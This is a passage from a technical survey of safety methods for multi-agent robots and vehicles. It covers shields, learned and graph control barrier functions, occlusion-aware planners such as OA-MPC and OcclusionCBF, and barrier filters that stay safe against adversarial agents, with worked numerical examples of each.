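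A single shield for all agents is hard to build because the game grows quickly with each added agent. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. On these maps the researchers could not build a single shield for more than two agents, so they divided the space into blocks and gave each block its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. In two tasks with four agents, training without shields led to about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes. With the smaller shields there were none, although the agents earned less reward in the second task, where their paths all crossed. The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the designer's rough description allows. For example, a robot that slides one cell further than the automaton allows can still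 cause a collision.

### When several neighbours are close

Barrier filters also have problems as teams grow, because the conditions for different neighbours can contradict each other. Suppose robot A is in a narrow aisle with B 2.5 metres ahead and C 2.5 metres behind. Both are coming towards A at 1 metre per second and can't slow down in time. Each pair has a margin of 0.5 metres, so with α = 1 the gap between them may shrink by no more than 0.5 metres per second. To meet both conditions, A would have to move backwards, away from B, and forwards, away from C, at 0.5 metres per second or more at the same time, which is impossible.

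Choi and colleagues train the policy to avoid such situations, so that the filter deals with one neighbour at a time. They first compute a barrier for a single pair of agents. For every combination of relative position and motion, they find the largest separation that the two agents could guarantee if both tried to keep apart, then subtract the required distance. This is done before operation, and for simulated air taxis it took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A second calculation assumes the worst possible behaviour from the other agent and gives a conflict range, a distance beyond which an agent can stay safe whatever the other does. For small Crazyflie drones that had to keep 0.5 metres apart, the conflict range was 1 metre.

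An agent provably has a safe action available as long as at most one neighbour is inside its conflict range and each pair is still safe on its own. The agent and that neighbour cooperate, while all the others can keep clear of the agent regardless of what it does. The proof does not guarantee safety for the whole team, because it covers only one agent's surroundings and that agent's neighbours may still conflict with each other.

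In operation, each agent's filter handles only the neighbour with the smallest barrier value. Training therefore adds a penalty when two or more neighbours are inside the conflict range and approaching, but not when only one is. The filter is off for the first half of training because early corrections would keep the agents from exploring. It is then turned on, and its required distance grows from zero to its final value.

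Choi and colleagues trained their layered method with four simulated drones and tested it with eight, which started and finished in two parallel lines, in random order. The method had no near collisions, in which two drones are closer than the required distance. DGPPO had them in 9.1% of the recorded data, and a filter with a hand-designed barrier had them in 8.8%. The comparison favours the layered method somewhat, since DGPPO has to learn its barrier without a model of the drones. In a test with three real drones that had to pass through the same two points, a team trained with the filter finished in 13 seconds. A team trained without it took 25 seconds because the filter, active during the test, kept one drone away from a busy point and the drone had to come round again.

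Air taxis are harder because they can't stop in mid-air. When eight of them merged into one corridor, near collisions made up 0.021% of the data, against 0.055% for a policy trained without any safety measures, and the average trip took 451 seconds instead of 676. With 16 aircraft in two crossing corridors, the near-collision rate barely improved, at 0.056% against 0.058%, although trips were still a third shorter. A policy trained with the filter but without the conflict penalty had the highest rate there, 0.129%. It also brought several aircraft into conflict range more often than the other two, which supports the view that conflicts between neighbours are a large part of the problem.

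### Learned barriers for changing neighbourhoods

GCBF+, a method from the group behind DGPPO, also uses a graph barrier. A neural network turns the agents and obstacles within an agent's sensor range into a single value h. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, write the condition for such a graph barrier as

Σₗ ∇ₗh·(f(xₗ) + g(xₗ)uₗ) ≥ −αh,

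where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, and ∇ₗh measures how h responds to the state of agent l. Whether A satisfies its condition therefore depends on B's action too, as in the example with two robots.

To train the barrier, the algorithm runs the current policy and labels states by whether a collision follows. It penalises the barrier network when its output h is negative for a safe state, is positive for an unsafe state, or shrinks too quickly. A quadratic program corrects the actions of a controller that heads for the goal, and a second network learns to imitate the corrected actions. In operation, each agent evaluates only this second network.

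Wang and colleagues tested GCBF+ in three crowded scenes, each with four agents and four obstacles. One agent stopped permanently in each of the first two scenes, and one hit an obstacle in the third. They blame the fixed goal-seeking controller and a filter that looks only one step ahead. Their alternative, HJB-GNN, also learns the long-run cost of reaching the goal. Its policy is trained to imitate an action that combines a push towards lower cost with a push towards higher h. The second push has zero weight when the goal-seeking action already satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise just enough weight to satisfy it.

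With HJB-GNN, all agents reached their goals in the three scenes. After training with eight agents, it also did better than GCBF+ in tests with 256 and 1,024 agents, and the gap widened as the researchers added obstacles. Eight real drones swapped places around a large moving obstacle, although training had included only stationary ones. The theorem guarantees that agents stay safe and reach their goals, but it assumes a valid barrier and a long-run cost that depends only on the agent's own distance from its goal, which is hard to reconcile with cases where a neighbour blocks the agent's way.

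A network trained to imitate a filter also doesn't inherit the filter's guarantee. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) add a learned correction to a finished MAPPO policy and train the correction to imitate a quadratic program. They describe the result as free of violations, but their table shows a violation rate of 3.3%. The rate was 31% for the uncorrected policy and 2.3% for MACPO, whose agents reached fewer targets. Their definition of the rate doesn't fit the figures in the table, so the exact values deserve little weight.

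### Keeping the filter inside the policy

HMARL-CBF keeps the quadratic program running and uses learning to adjust it. A high-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle: cruise, speed up, yield, or change lane to the left or right. The program then finds the acceleration and steering that carry out the skill. It must satisfy the barrier conditions, even if that means missing the targets for speed and heading. A second learned policy sets the program's parameters, including α and the size of the safety zone around each vehicle. Ahmad and colleagues calculate how the program's solution changes with each parameter, so training can improve the parameters directly.

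They tested the method in five simulated traffic scenes with 15 to 40 vehicles. Depending on the scene and the version of the algorithm, 93% to 99% of vehicles reached their destinations without crashing or leaving the road. Four methods without barriers managed between 0% and 85%. The comparison isn't quite even, since those methods had no model of the vehicle. But removing parts of HMARL-CBF gives a cleaner test:

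| Version of HMARL-CBF | Success at the bottleneck | Success at the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99% | 97% |
| Random choice of skills | 65% | 86% |
| Road-edge conditions dropped at random half the time | 55% | 80% |
| Low-level controller without barriers | 0% | 14% |
| Fixed parameters in the quadratic program | 0% | 0% |

The barriers matter most, but they aren't enough for good driving. With the barriers in place but the parameters fixed at the ends of their allowed ranges, no vehicle succeeded in these two scenes. The method's safety theorem assumes that the vehicles satisfy the barrier conditions at every moment, so it doesn't prove that the program always has a solution.

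### Deadlock and inaccurate models

A filter can maintain safety and still keep the team from reaching its goals. For example, the two robots that approached each other head-on slow down as they near the two-metre limit and end up stuck face to face, because neither can pass and no permitted action brings either closer to its goal. A filter that always picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one is not designed to send one robot back to a side aisle, so the policy or a traffic rule has to do that.

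The choice of α or γ also affects the outcome. In Berducci and colleagues' simulations, the same robot with the same controller reached its goal with some coefficients and failed with others, partly because the other robots reacted to how assertively it drove. The best value depended on the number of robots and how much distance the others kept. Their method therefore uses a learned policy to adjust γ as the situation changes. Because the robot can't observe how the others make their decisions, the method limits the probability of a safety violation rather than guaranteeing that none will occur.

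The harm from an inaccurate model depends on how much the robot can still correct. Suppose the two robots drift together 0.1 metres per second faster than their filter calculates. With α = 1, their distance settles at 1.9 metres, because the filter makes them back away as soon as the margin becomes negative. Weak brakes are worse, because a robot that is already braking as hard as it can has no way to compensate. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, 4 metres from a worker, is at the braking barrier's limit. If its brakes deliver 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1, it needs 2.5 metres to stop and ends up 1.5 metres from the worker. Designing for the weaker brakes avoids this, but the robot must then begin to brake half a metre earlier every time.

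HMARL-CBF offers some evidence that a filter can tolerate small errors in its model. Its filter used a simple model of a car, while the simulator calculated the motion with a more detailed physics engine. HMARL-CBF didn't vary the size of that error, so its results don't show how large an error a filter can tolerate. Even with an accurate model, the quadratic program, like Def-MARL and DGPPO, doesn't account for a worker the robot hasn't detected.

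## Staying clear of agents that cannot be seen

Robot A can work out where an undetected worker might be, even though it cannot measits distance from that worker. Most methods find the regions that could hold an unseen agent and expand each one by the distance the agent could travel at its assumed top speed. They let the robot proceed only while it has a manoeuvre, such as braking, that avoids the expanded regions. As the robot sees more of its surroundings, they remove the parts of these regions that it can see are empty.

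### Regions that grow and shrink

*OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) finds hidden regions with a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If two neighbouring beams return very different distances, one has hit a nearby corner and the other has passed it. The line between the points they hit is the edge of a hidden region, and an agent could cross it at any moment, in any direction. The planner surrounds this edge with a capsule, a strip with rounded ends, and widens the capsule for each later step of the plan. If the agent's top speed is 1.5 metres per second and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the capsule grows by 15 centimetres per step.

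Each new scan can only narrow down where a hidden agent might be, because the agent must be somewhere that the scan has not shown to be empty and that it could have reached since the last scan. Suppose A sees that the nearest 3 metres of an aisle are empty, and then a passing robot blocks its view for a second. An agent from further back could have come 1.5 metres closer in that time, so the nearest 1.5 metres are still empty. Without the earlier scan, A would have to treat the whole aisle as possibly occupied.

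### A blind crossing

Suppose A approaches the crossing at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds. It travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. It must therefore decide whether to cross by the time it is 1.2 metres away. From there, it needs 1.5 seconds to clear the crossing at its current speed.

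At that moment, the nearest place where an unseen agent could be is 3 metres from A's path. If agents move no faster than 1.5 metres per second, one would take at least 2 seconds to reach the path. A will have left the crossing half a second before then, so it may go. If agents can move at 3 metres per second, one could arrive after 1 second, while A is still in the crossing, so A must slow down.

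Slowing down lets A get closer before it has to decide, so it can see further round the corner. Suppose the corner of the shelf is 1.5 metres to the side of A's path, and other agents drive along a line 1.2 metres beyond the corner. From 1.2 metres before the crossing, A can see 1.5 × (1.2 + 1.2)/1.2 = 3 metres along that line. At 1 metre per second, A needs only 0.35 metres to stop, so it can wait to decide until it is 0.35 metres from the crossing, where it can see 1.5 × (0.35 + 1.2)/0.35, or about 6.6 metres. An agent at 3 metres per second would need 2.2 seconds to cover that distance, and A needs 2.15 seconds to clear the crossing, so A can go without speeding up again. An agent that keeps close to the shelf would stay hidden for longer, which is why real methods check the whole hidden region and not just one line.

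### Plans that keep a way out

OA-MPC uses model predictive control, so it replans at every step. Every plan must avoid the growing capsules and end with the robot stopped. If a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, because the robot can follow the rest of its old plan and then stay where it is. New scans cannot invalidate that plan, since they never enlarge the region predicted for a given moment. The proof assumes that the top speed is correct and that the sensor never reports an occupied place as empty.

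OA-MPC also counts a stopped robot as safe even if an agent then runs into it. Firoozi and colleagues argue that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is unlikely to suffer a major injury and bears the fault. That is reasonable when a worker bumps into a stopped robot, but less so when the robot has stopped in front of a loaded truck. In simulation, OA-MPC took 37 milliseconds per plan on average and 61 at most, compared with an average of 23 for a planner that ignored hidden agents. Both fit within the 100 milliseconds between updates. In tests with a small wheeled robot, OA-MPC took wider turns around blind corners.

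A robot can react once a hidden agent appears, so it does not have to avoid every place the agent could reach. *Safe Occlusion-Aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) uses this to reduce caution while keeping a worst-case guarantee. It treats the encounter as a game in which the hidden agent tries to cause a collision and the vehicle tries to avoid one. In the example, A takes 1.1 seconds to stop, including the delay. An agent moving at 1.5 metres per second can hit A before it stops only if the agent starts within 1.65 metres of A's braking path.

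Chung, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Exact, Efficient, and Safe Occlusion-Aware Planning Using AH-Polyhedrons*, turn this idea into a quick check. They compute a danger zone, which contains every position and speed from which an agent could hit the robot before it stops. They also compute the forward hidden set, which contains every position and speed that an agent now out of sight could have one step later. If the two sets do not overlap, the proposed action is safe. Both are unions of AH-polyhedrons, shapes of the form

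{Cx + d : Ax ≤ b},

where the inequalities Ax ≤ b define a flat-sided shape, and C and d stretch, flatten and shift it. For each pair of shapes, a linear program searches for a point that lies in both. The action passes if every search fails.

The check adds no padding to the shapes if the agents have linear dynamics and straight-edged outlines. Padding can matter a great deal in a car park, the setting Chung and colleagues had in mind. OA-MPC represents the robot as a circle, and a circle that covers a car 4.6 metres long and 1.85 metres wide is almost 5 metres across. The car then could not pass between two hidden regions 4 metres apart, although it would fit with more than a metre to spare on each side.

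The planner chooses an acceleration by testing one value, halving the range and testing again. Ten tests narrow a range of 4 metres per second squared to 0.004. The search relies on slower driving always being safer, which holds if the car only has to stop but could fail if it is already in the crossing. Chung and colleagues report a 100% safety rate in simulations, in a replay of recorded car-park traffic and on a small car with lidar. This rate excludes steps in which the planner found no action and the car fell back on braking.

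Contingency planners prepare two trajectories at once. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute an exploration trajectory that makes progress and a more cautious fallback trajectory. The two share their first segment, so the vehicle can start driving before it knows which one it will need. Each trajectory has a speed limit based on imaginary vehicles placed in the hidden lanes. In simulation, the vehicle got through a busy blind junction in 12.5 seconds, compared with 16.4 and 17.9 seconds for two other planners. A version that ignored hidden vehicles crashed. But the speed limits depend on a risk score and on thresholds that the designer chooses, and they never fall below a set minimum, so the method doesn't guarantee that the vehicle can avoid every possible hidden vehicle.

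*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) keeps the worst-case guarantee. Its planner builds a tree of possible trajectories and keeps a trajectory only if the vehicle could still brake safely at the end of it, whatever hidden road users did within the traffic rules. From these, it chooses the one with the lowest cost if nobody emerges. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors correctly detect everything in view.

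In their test, a car approached the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second, and its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, so it had to slow to about 11.3 metres per second before the crest to be able to stop within 15. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. When the researchers added a safety filter to this planner, the car kept its speed for two seconds, braked hard whether or not anything was there, and accelerated rapidly if the road was clear. The contingency planner slowed the car earlier and more gently, and the filter never had to intervene. A filter can therefore be enough for safety, but smooth driving requires a planner that anticipates when the filter would intervene.

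### OcclusionCBF: a filter for hidden agents

These planners can protect a robot only if they choose its trajectory. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts similar reasoning into a safety filter, which works with any controller. The filter extends the backup CBF, whose barrier is the smallest margin along a simulated backup manoeuvre, to regions that grow over time.

The filter first encloses each hidden region in a convex polygon. Side l of the polygon lies on the line aₗ·q = bₗ, where aₗ is a vector of length 1 that points outwards. To predict where an agent could be s seconds from now, the filter moves every side outwards. The robot's margin from side l is then

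ψₗ = aₗ·p − bₗ − r − vs,

where p is the robot's position, v the agents' top speed and r an allowance for the size of both bodies and for measurement error. Between observations, bₗ also grows at speed v. The robot is outside the region if at least one of these margins is zero or more. If A is 3 metres from the nearest side, r is 0.6 metres and v is 1 metre per second, its margin for a moment 2 seconds ahead is 0.4 metres.

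The filter needs a barrier without kinks, so it replaces the largest margin with a smooth approximation that never exceeds it. Both this approximation and the polygon make the filter slightly more cautious. When two sides of the polygon that meet at a right angle both move outwards by 1 metre, their corner moves by 1.41 metres, although no agent could have gone further than 1 metre.

Next, the filter simulates the backup policy for a fixed time T. At each moment, the simulated robot must be outside the regions predicted for that moment. At the end, it must be in a terminal set, a set of states from which the backup policy can keep it outside the regions as they continue to grow. An ever-growing region eventually reaches a stationary robot, and OcclusionCBF makes no exception for stopped robots, so its backup policy may have to retreat instead of just stopping. A state is recoverable if the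 simulated manoeuvre meets both conditions.

The last step is the same kind of quadratic program as in other barrier filters. For each future moment τ within the next T seconds, let m(τ) be the margin between the robot's simulated position at τ and the region predicted for τ. The action must satisfy

dm(τ)/dt ≥ −α m(τ) for every such τ,

along with a similar condition on the margin by which the simulation ends inside the terminal set. Here t is the present time and τ stays fixed as t advances. Each condition therefore limits how quickly the present action may use up the margin at one particular future moment.

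This also explains why the program has a solution whenever the robot is in a recoverable state. If the robot takes the backup action, neither its simulated position at τ nor the region predicted for τ changes. No margin shrinks, so the backup action meets every condition. As time passes, new moments enter at the far end of the simulation, and the terminal set ensures that their margins start at zero or above. The robot therefore stays in recoverable states and the program remains solvable, a property called recursive feasibility. As a result, the robot avoids every hidden agent whose motion the predicted regions cover.

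Kim and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated area of 30 by 30 metres, where moving obstacles hid one another. They used one robot that sets its speed and turning rate directly and another that sets its acceleration and so cannot stop at once. Both had a top speed of 1 metre per second, also the speed the filter assumed for hidden obstacles. For each robot and number of obstacles, the researchers ran every method on the same 100 random scenes. A trial succeeded if the robot reached all its waypoints without a collision and the controller always found an action.

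In the most crowded scenes, OcclusionCBF succeeded in 86% of trials with the first robot (30 obstacles) and 70% with the second (50 obstacles). In every setting, it succeeded more often than the five comparison methods, which were an ordinary barrier filter that reacts only to visible obstacles and four predictive planners. The average computing times per update were as follows:

| Method | Robot that sets its speed, 10 to 30 obstacles | Robot that sets its acceleration, 10 to 50 obstacles |
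|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 0.7–0.8 ms | 0.6–0.8 ms |
| OcclusionCBF | 4.1–4.5 ms | 1.6–3.9 ms |
| Planner with one trajectory and one combined risk region | 7.3–8.7 ms | 13.0–15.4 ms |
| Control-Tree, with a branch for each guess about hidden agents | 48.3–58.9 ms | 106.7–117.0 ms |
| Zheng and colleagues' contingency planner | 76.9–80.5 ms | 87.4–89.4 ms |
| OA-MPC | 69.2–117.5 ms | 93.8–186.9 ms |

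The simulation used 50-millisecond steps, and the three slowest planners nearly always took longer than that. The comparison puts OA-MPC at a disadvantage, since it assumes that the objects blocking the view do not move, as Kim and colleagues point out. OA-MPC and the contingency planner also ran faster in their developers' own tests, so the difference in speed depends on the scene and the software.

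In a hardware test, a wall hid a small wheeled robot approaching a crossing. With the ordinary filter, the controlled robot reacted only when the other robot came into view, and the two collided. With OcclusionCBF, the controlled robot steered away from the hidden region before it detected anything, and then reached its goal. The test shows that OcclusionCBF runs on a real robot, but a single scene provides little evidence of how often it would fail.

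### Why trials fail despite the theorem

A method with a proof of safety still failed in 30 of 100 trials in the hardest setting. Kim and colleagues don't give the cause of each failure, but the simulations depart from the theorem's conditions in several ways.

The theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the robot is in a recoverable state again after each new observation, but it cannot ensure this. A moving obstacle can hide floor that was in view a moment earlier, and the filter then draws a new polygon around the hidden area. If the polygon crosses the robot's backup path, the robot is in a state that the theorem doesn't cover, even though it followed the filter exactly. Among 50 moving obstacles, this could happen often.

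The theorem also requires the conditions to hold at every future moment, but the program checks them only at sampled moments. If the samples were 0.05 seconds apart and the robot and a region were moving towards each other at 1 metre per second each, the gap could shrink by 10 centimetres between two checks.

The simulations probably depart most from the theorem in their terminal set. They use a simple substitute, which requires a certain clearance from the region at the end of the backup manoeuvre. At the edge of this set, the theorem requires the robot to move away at least as fast as the region grows, which is 1 metre per second and also the robot's top speed. For the robot controlled through its acceleration, the simulated manoeuvre lasts only 0.25 seconds, long enough to change its speed along each axis by at most 0.25 metres per second. The required clearance of 0.5 metres equals its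 braking distance from top speed, but braking takes a second, during which the region grows by another metre.

Kim and colleagues also ran a version that let the robot break the terminal condition at a penalty. This version has no guarantee, yet it succeeded more often in the denser scenes with that robot. So in some of the original failures, the filter probably found no permitted action even though the robot could still have avoided a collision.

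### Worst cases and probabilities

Critics of worst-case reasoning say it makes robots too cautious. In the crossing example, A had to slow down when the assumed top speed rose from 1.5 to 3 metres per second. Even if only one worker in a thousand runs, A must slow down at every blind corner. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, add that a vehicle may be unable to move if it must rule out every possible hidden danger.

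They instead limit the probability of a violation. Let Ψ be the estimated probability that the vehicle stays safe over a set period, given what it can observe, and let ε be the tolerated risk. The controller applies a barrier condition to this probability:

dΨ/dt ≥ −α(Ψ − (1 − ε)).

Ψ may fall at a limited rate when it is above 1 − ε, but must rise when it is below. The researchers estimated Ψ by simulating many drives from each position and speed. In each, the car kept its speed until a pedestrian came into view and then braked.

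Suppose ε is 0.1, α is 0.2 per second and Ψ has fallen to 0.85. The condition then requires Ψ to rise by at least 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 per second. Suppose also that Ψ falls by 0.005 for each metre the car advances and by 0.05 for each extra metre per second of speed. At 6 metres per second, the car's progress alone lowers Ψ by 0.03 per second. For Ψ to rise by 0.01 per second instead, the car must brake at 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 metres per second squared.

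Wang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked truck that hid pedestrians from an approaching car. They ran 50 random trials for each starting position and speed. The table gives the share of safe trials and the travel time.

| Method | Start 180 m back at 2 m/s | Start 120 m back at 6 m/s | Start 60 m back at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on probability | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
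| Braking at any estimated risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stopping at the junction | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| OA-MPC | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driver | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Cruise control | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The limit on probability was about as safe as the most cautious methods and much faster. OA-MPC's collisions do not refute its proof, because Wang and colleagues gave it an inaccurate model of the car, which breaks one of the proof's assumptions. The probabilistic method also had an advantage, because its estimates came from simulations in which pedestrians appeared as often, and walked as fast, as in the tests. If a shift change filled the aisles with people, estimates from a quiet afternoon would be too optimistic. An adversarial agent that waits behind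 the shelf for the right moment does not follow any distribution of pedestrian arrivals and speeds.

Defenders of worst-case reasoning can reply that much of the excess caution comes from how a planner applies it. Chung and colleagues remove the padding around the shapes, and Zhang and Fisac don't require the vehicle to stay clear of agents it could still brake for. Nyberg and colleagues replace late emergency stops with early, gentle slowing. The assumed top speed still causes caution, but a site manager can lower it, for example by banning running and limiting the speed of trucks near blind corners. If people obey these rules, the robots can drive faster without more risk. The worst case is therefore a good basis for planning in a warehouse, but it is harder to do without probabilities on a public road, where the highest possible speed is far above the usual one.

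### Learning where hidden agents are likely to be

A learned model can estimate the risk at a particular junction from the road layout and past traffic. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict risk at points along a vehicle's path. Recorded traffic contains few close encounters with hidden vehicles, so they add artificial ones. A generative model places vehicles in hidden lanes and steers them towards the vehicle being trained, while keeping them near the road.

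The researchers use these scenes to compute a risk map that combines how much traffic is likely to pass through each spot with where it would collide with the vehicle. They train the network to predict the map's values from the visible area and the road layout. A planner then adds a penalty equal to the predicted risk times the square of the speed. Halving the speed in a risky spot cuts this penalty by three quarters, so the vehicle slows down before anyone appears. Each prediction takes 6.67 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card.

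Jia and colleagues compared planners on 100 recorded scenes with hidden vehicles from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Their main measure was time to collision, how long it would take two vehicles to collide if they kept moving as they were. With the risk map, the shortest time to collision in a scene averaged 7.72 seconds. The average was 4.37 seconds for a planner that set speed limits with the same simplified reachable-set calculation that Zheng and colleagues use, and 3.59 seconds for a planner that ignored hidden vehicles. Training the risk map without the artificial scenes reduced its average to 4.91 seconds, so those scenes account for much of the gain.

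Another planner in the comparison used Scene Informer, a network that predicts whether a hidden area is occupied and how a vehicle there would probably move. It reached 4.32 seconds. Jia and colleagues argue that a map of risky places is more reliable, because nobody can precisely predict the path of an unseen vehicle. This is plausible, since a risk map can mark both paths if a hidden vehicle could turn left or go straight, while a planner that prepares only for the more likely path leaves the other unguarded.

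Jia and colleagues also say that reachable-set methods are too cautious, but their experiments do not test this. They report no travel times, and a vehicle that drove very slowly through every scene could also have long times to collision. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react. A learned map does not guarantee safety, since the network can miss a danger that was rare in training.

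Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty at blind junctions. Suppose an agent emerges in one crossing out of 1,000, and the penalty is 100 for a collision and 0.2 for each time the robot slows down. If rushing always leads to a collision when an agent emerges, its expected penalty is 100/1,000 = 0.1 per crossing, which is less than 0.2, so training favours rushing. A higher collision penalty would change that, but the robot would still have about a 37% chance of never meeting an emerging agent in 1,000 training crossings. Wang and colleagues add that such a policy has to learn a safe reaction to something that does not appear in its sensor data, and that it needs examples of every kind of situation. TransFuser's results in their tests are consistent with this, but it learned by imitating an expert driver, not by reinforcement learning. A policy trained with rewards could still drive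 if a filter such as OcclusionCBF corrected its actions.

### Moving in order to see more

A robot can also choose its path to reveal hidden areas sooner, which roboticists call active perception. *Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller) forecasts how the risk from hidden areas will change over the next moments and adds it to the planner's cost function, so the planner can favour a movement that will soon improve the view. OA-MPC has no such term, but it still gains some visibility because staying away from a hidden region usually means taking a wider turn.

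Zheng and colleagues object that expert drivers usually keep to their path at a blind junction and change only their speed. The crossing example gives a further reason to prefer slowing down. Slowing down improves the view on both sides, but moving away from one corner can worsen the view past another. From 1.2 metres before the crossing, A can see 3 metres along the other agents' line. If A drove 0.75 metres further from the corner, it would see 4.5 metres, and an agent at 3 metres per second would take 1.5 seconds to arrive, just long enough for A to clear the crossing. But if another shelf stands 1.5 metres to the other side of A's original path, the same move halves the distance to that shelf's corner. A would then see only 1.5 metres in that direction, and an agent could arrive from there in half a second.

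## Keeping a safe distance from agents that try to collide

An adversarial agent may come out from behind the shelves and steer straight at robot A. A filter that relies on the other robot to help avoid a collision then fails, as it did when robot B ignored its part of the joint solution. The filter can guarantee safety only if it accounts for the worst action the other agent can physically take.

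### The worst action

Since each agent moves according to its own f and g, the rate dh/dt in the barrier condition is a sum with one term per agent. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, replace each adversary's term with the lowest value it can take and require the normal agents to make up for it:

Σᵢ ∇ᵢh·(fᵢ + gᵢuᵢ) + Σⱼ min ∇ⱼh·(fⱼ + gⱼuⱼ) ≥ −αh.

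Here i indexes the normal agents and j the adversaries, and each minimum is over all the actions uⱼ that adversary j can carry out. A small linear program finds each minimum. The normal agents then solve the usual quadratic program with the adversaries' terms as fixed numbers. The guarantee doesn't depend on an adversary's tactics, because no action within its limits can lower h faster than the minimum.

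Suppose again that A and B are 3 metres apart and must stay 2 metres apart, so h is 1 metre, and that α is 1 per second. If B is an adversary with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, A's speed towards B must satisfy

v_A ≤ h − 0.8 = 0.2 metres per second.

With a cooperative B, A could have driven at 0.5 metres per second. If B keeps coming at full speed and A always uses the highest permitted speed, A stops after about 0.2 seconds and then reverses, at a speed that approaches 0.8 metres per second. After five seconds the robots are still just over 2 metres apart, but A is 3 metres behind its starting point. A shelf at that point would prevent A from retreating further.

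### When no safe action exists

An adversary with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second changes the limit to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so A must immediately retreat at 0.2 metres per second. The required retreat speed is 1.2 − h, which rises as the margin h shrinks. If A can reverse at no more than 1 metre per second, it has no permitted action once h is below 0.2 metres.

If B moves at full speed and A retreats only as fast as the condition requires, A reaches that point after 1.6 seconds. The margin then shrinks by 0.2 metres per second even with A in full reverse, so A breaks the two-metre rule one second later. If A had reversed at full speed from the start, it would have obeyed the rule for five seconds instead of 2.6. A retreats too slowly at first because the filter picks the permitted action nearest to the one the policy proposes, and the condition covers only the present rate of change. In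 a straight chase, no filter can keep A at a safe distance from a faster pursuer indefinitely, so A needs somewhere to turn off.

Slower adversaries can also force a collision if they surround a normal agent or pin it against an obstacle. Usevitch and Panagou give both cases as examples and leave open which starting states guarantee a permitted action at all later times. When their quadratic program has no solution, each normal agent takes the action that raises h fastest. Usevitch and Panagou prove that this fallback keeps the team safe if, everywhere near the edge of the safe set, the normal agents' strongest effort outweighs the adversaries' strongest effort by a sufficient margin. On open floor, A's full reverse outweighs B's approach at 0.8 metres per second but not at 1.2.

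### What can happen between two decisions

A robot's computer chooses an action and keeps it for a short interval, so the barrier condition may hold when the action is chosen but fail before the next choice. Suppose that A chooses every 0.05 seconds. If A drives at up to 1 metre per second and B at up to 0.8, they close at up to 1.8 metres per second, and h can fall by 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09 metres between choices. With α = 1, the permitted closing speed can fall by 0.09 metres per second. A must subtract this in advance, which lowers its own limit from 0.2 to 0.11 metres per second.

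The most recent version of the general bound is in Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*. The right-hand side of the barrier condition becomes −αh + δ, with

δ = Δt (L_F + L_G b_u + αL_H)(b_F + b_G b_u).

Δt is the interval between decisions, and b_u is the largest size of the joint action. The constants b_F and b_G are upper limits on f and g, so the second bracket is the fastest the state can change. The first bracket limits how much the barrier condition can change per unit of change in the state. In it, L_F and L_G account for the two parts of dh/dt, and L_H accounts for h itself. For the two robots on a line, L_F, L_G and b_F are zero, b_G is 1, L_H is √2 and b_u is √(1² + 0.8²), or about 1.28. The bound is therefore 0.05 × 1.41 × 1.28, or about 0.091 metres per second, almost the same as the direct calculation.

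Both figures are conservative. If A drives at 0.11 metres per second, the robots approach each other at no more than 0.91 metres per second, so h falls by less than 5 centimetres per interval rather than 9.

The bound from 2021 has the same structure, but it limits the change in the state with an exponential function of the interval. It also adds a term for disturbances, such as wheels that slip, and allows agents to decide at slightly different times. Each normal agent then uses the latest actions that the other normal agents have broadcast, so the guarantee holds only if those messages are true. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, also cover bounded measurement errors, and they tested their method on a model of a wheeled robot avoiding obstacles. If A's sensor could overstate the distance to B by 5 centimetres, for example,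 A's limit would drop by a further 0.05 metres per second, to 0.06 metres per second.

Usevitch and Panagou tested the margin in a simulation with five wheeled robots, two of which chased the nearest normal robot at up to half the normal robots' top speed. The normal robots never broke a safety limit with the margin, but they broke one for a time when it was set to zero. The margin was large. Their h uses squared distances, so for two robots 2 units apart, the margin of 8.06 equals about 2 units per second of closing speed, half the normal robots' top speed. In a second simulation, they had four adversaries chase four normal agents in three dimensions among ten obstacles, again without a violation. The adversaries were also slower in this test, moving at 2.25 units per second while the normal agents moved at 3, so neither test covers the case in which the theory is weakest.

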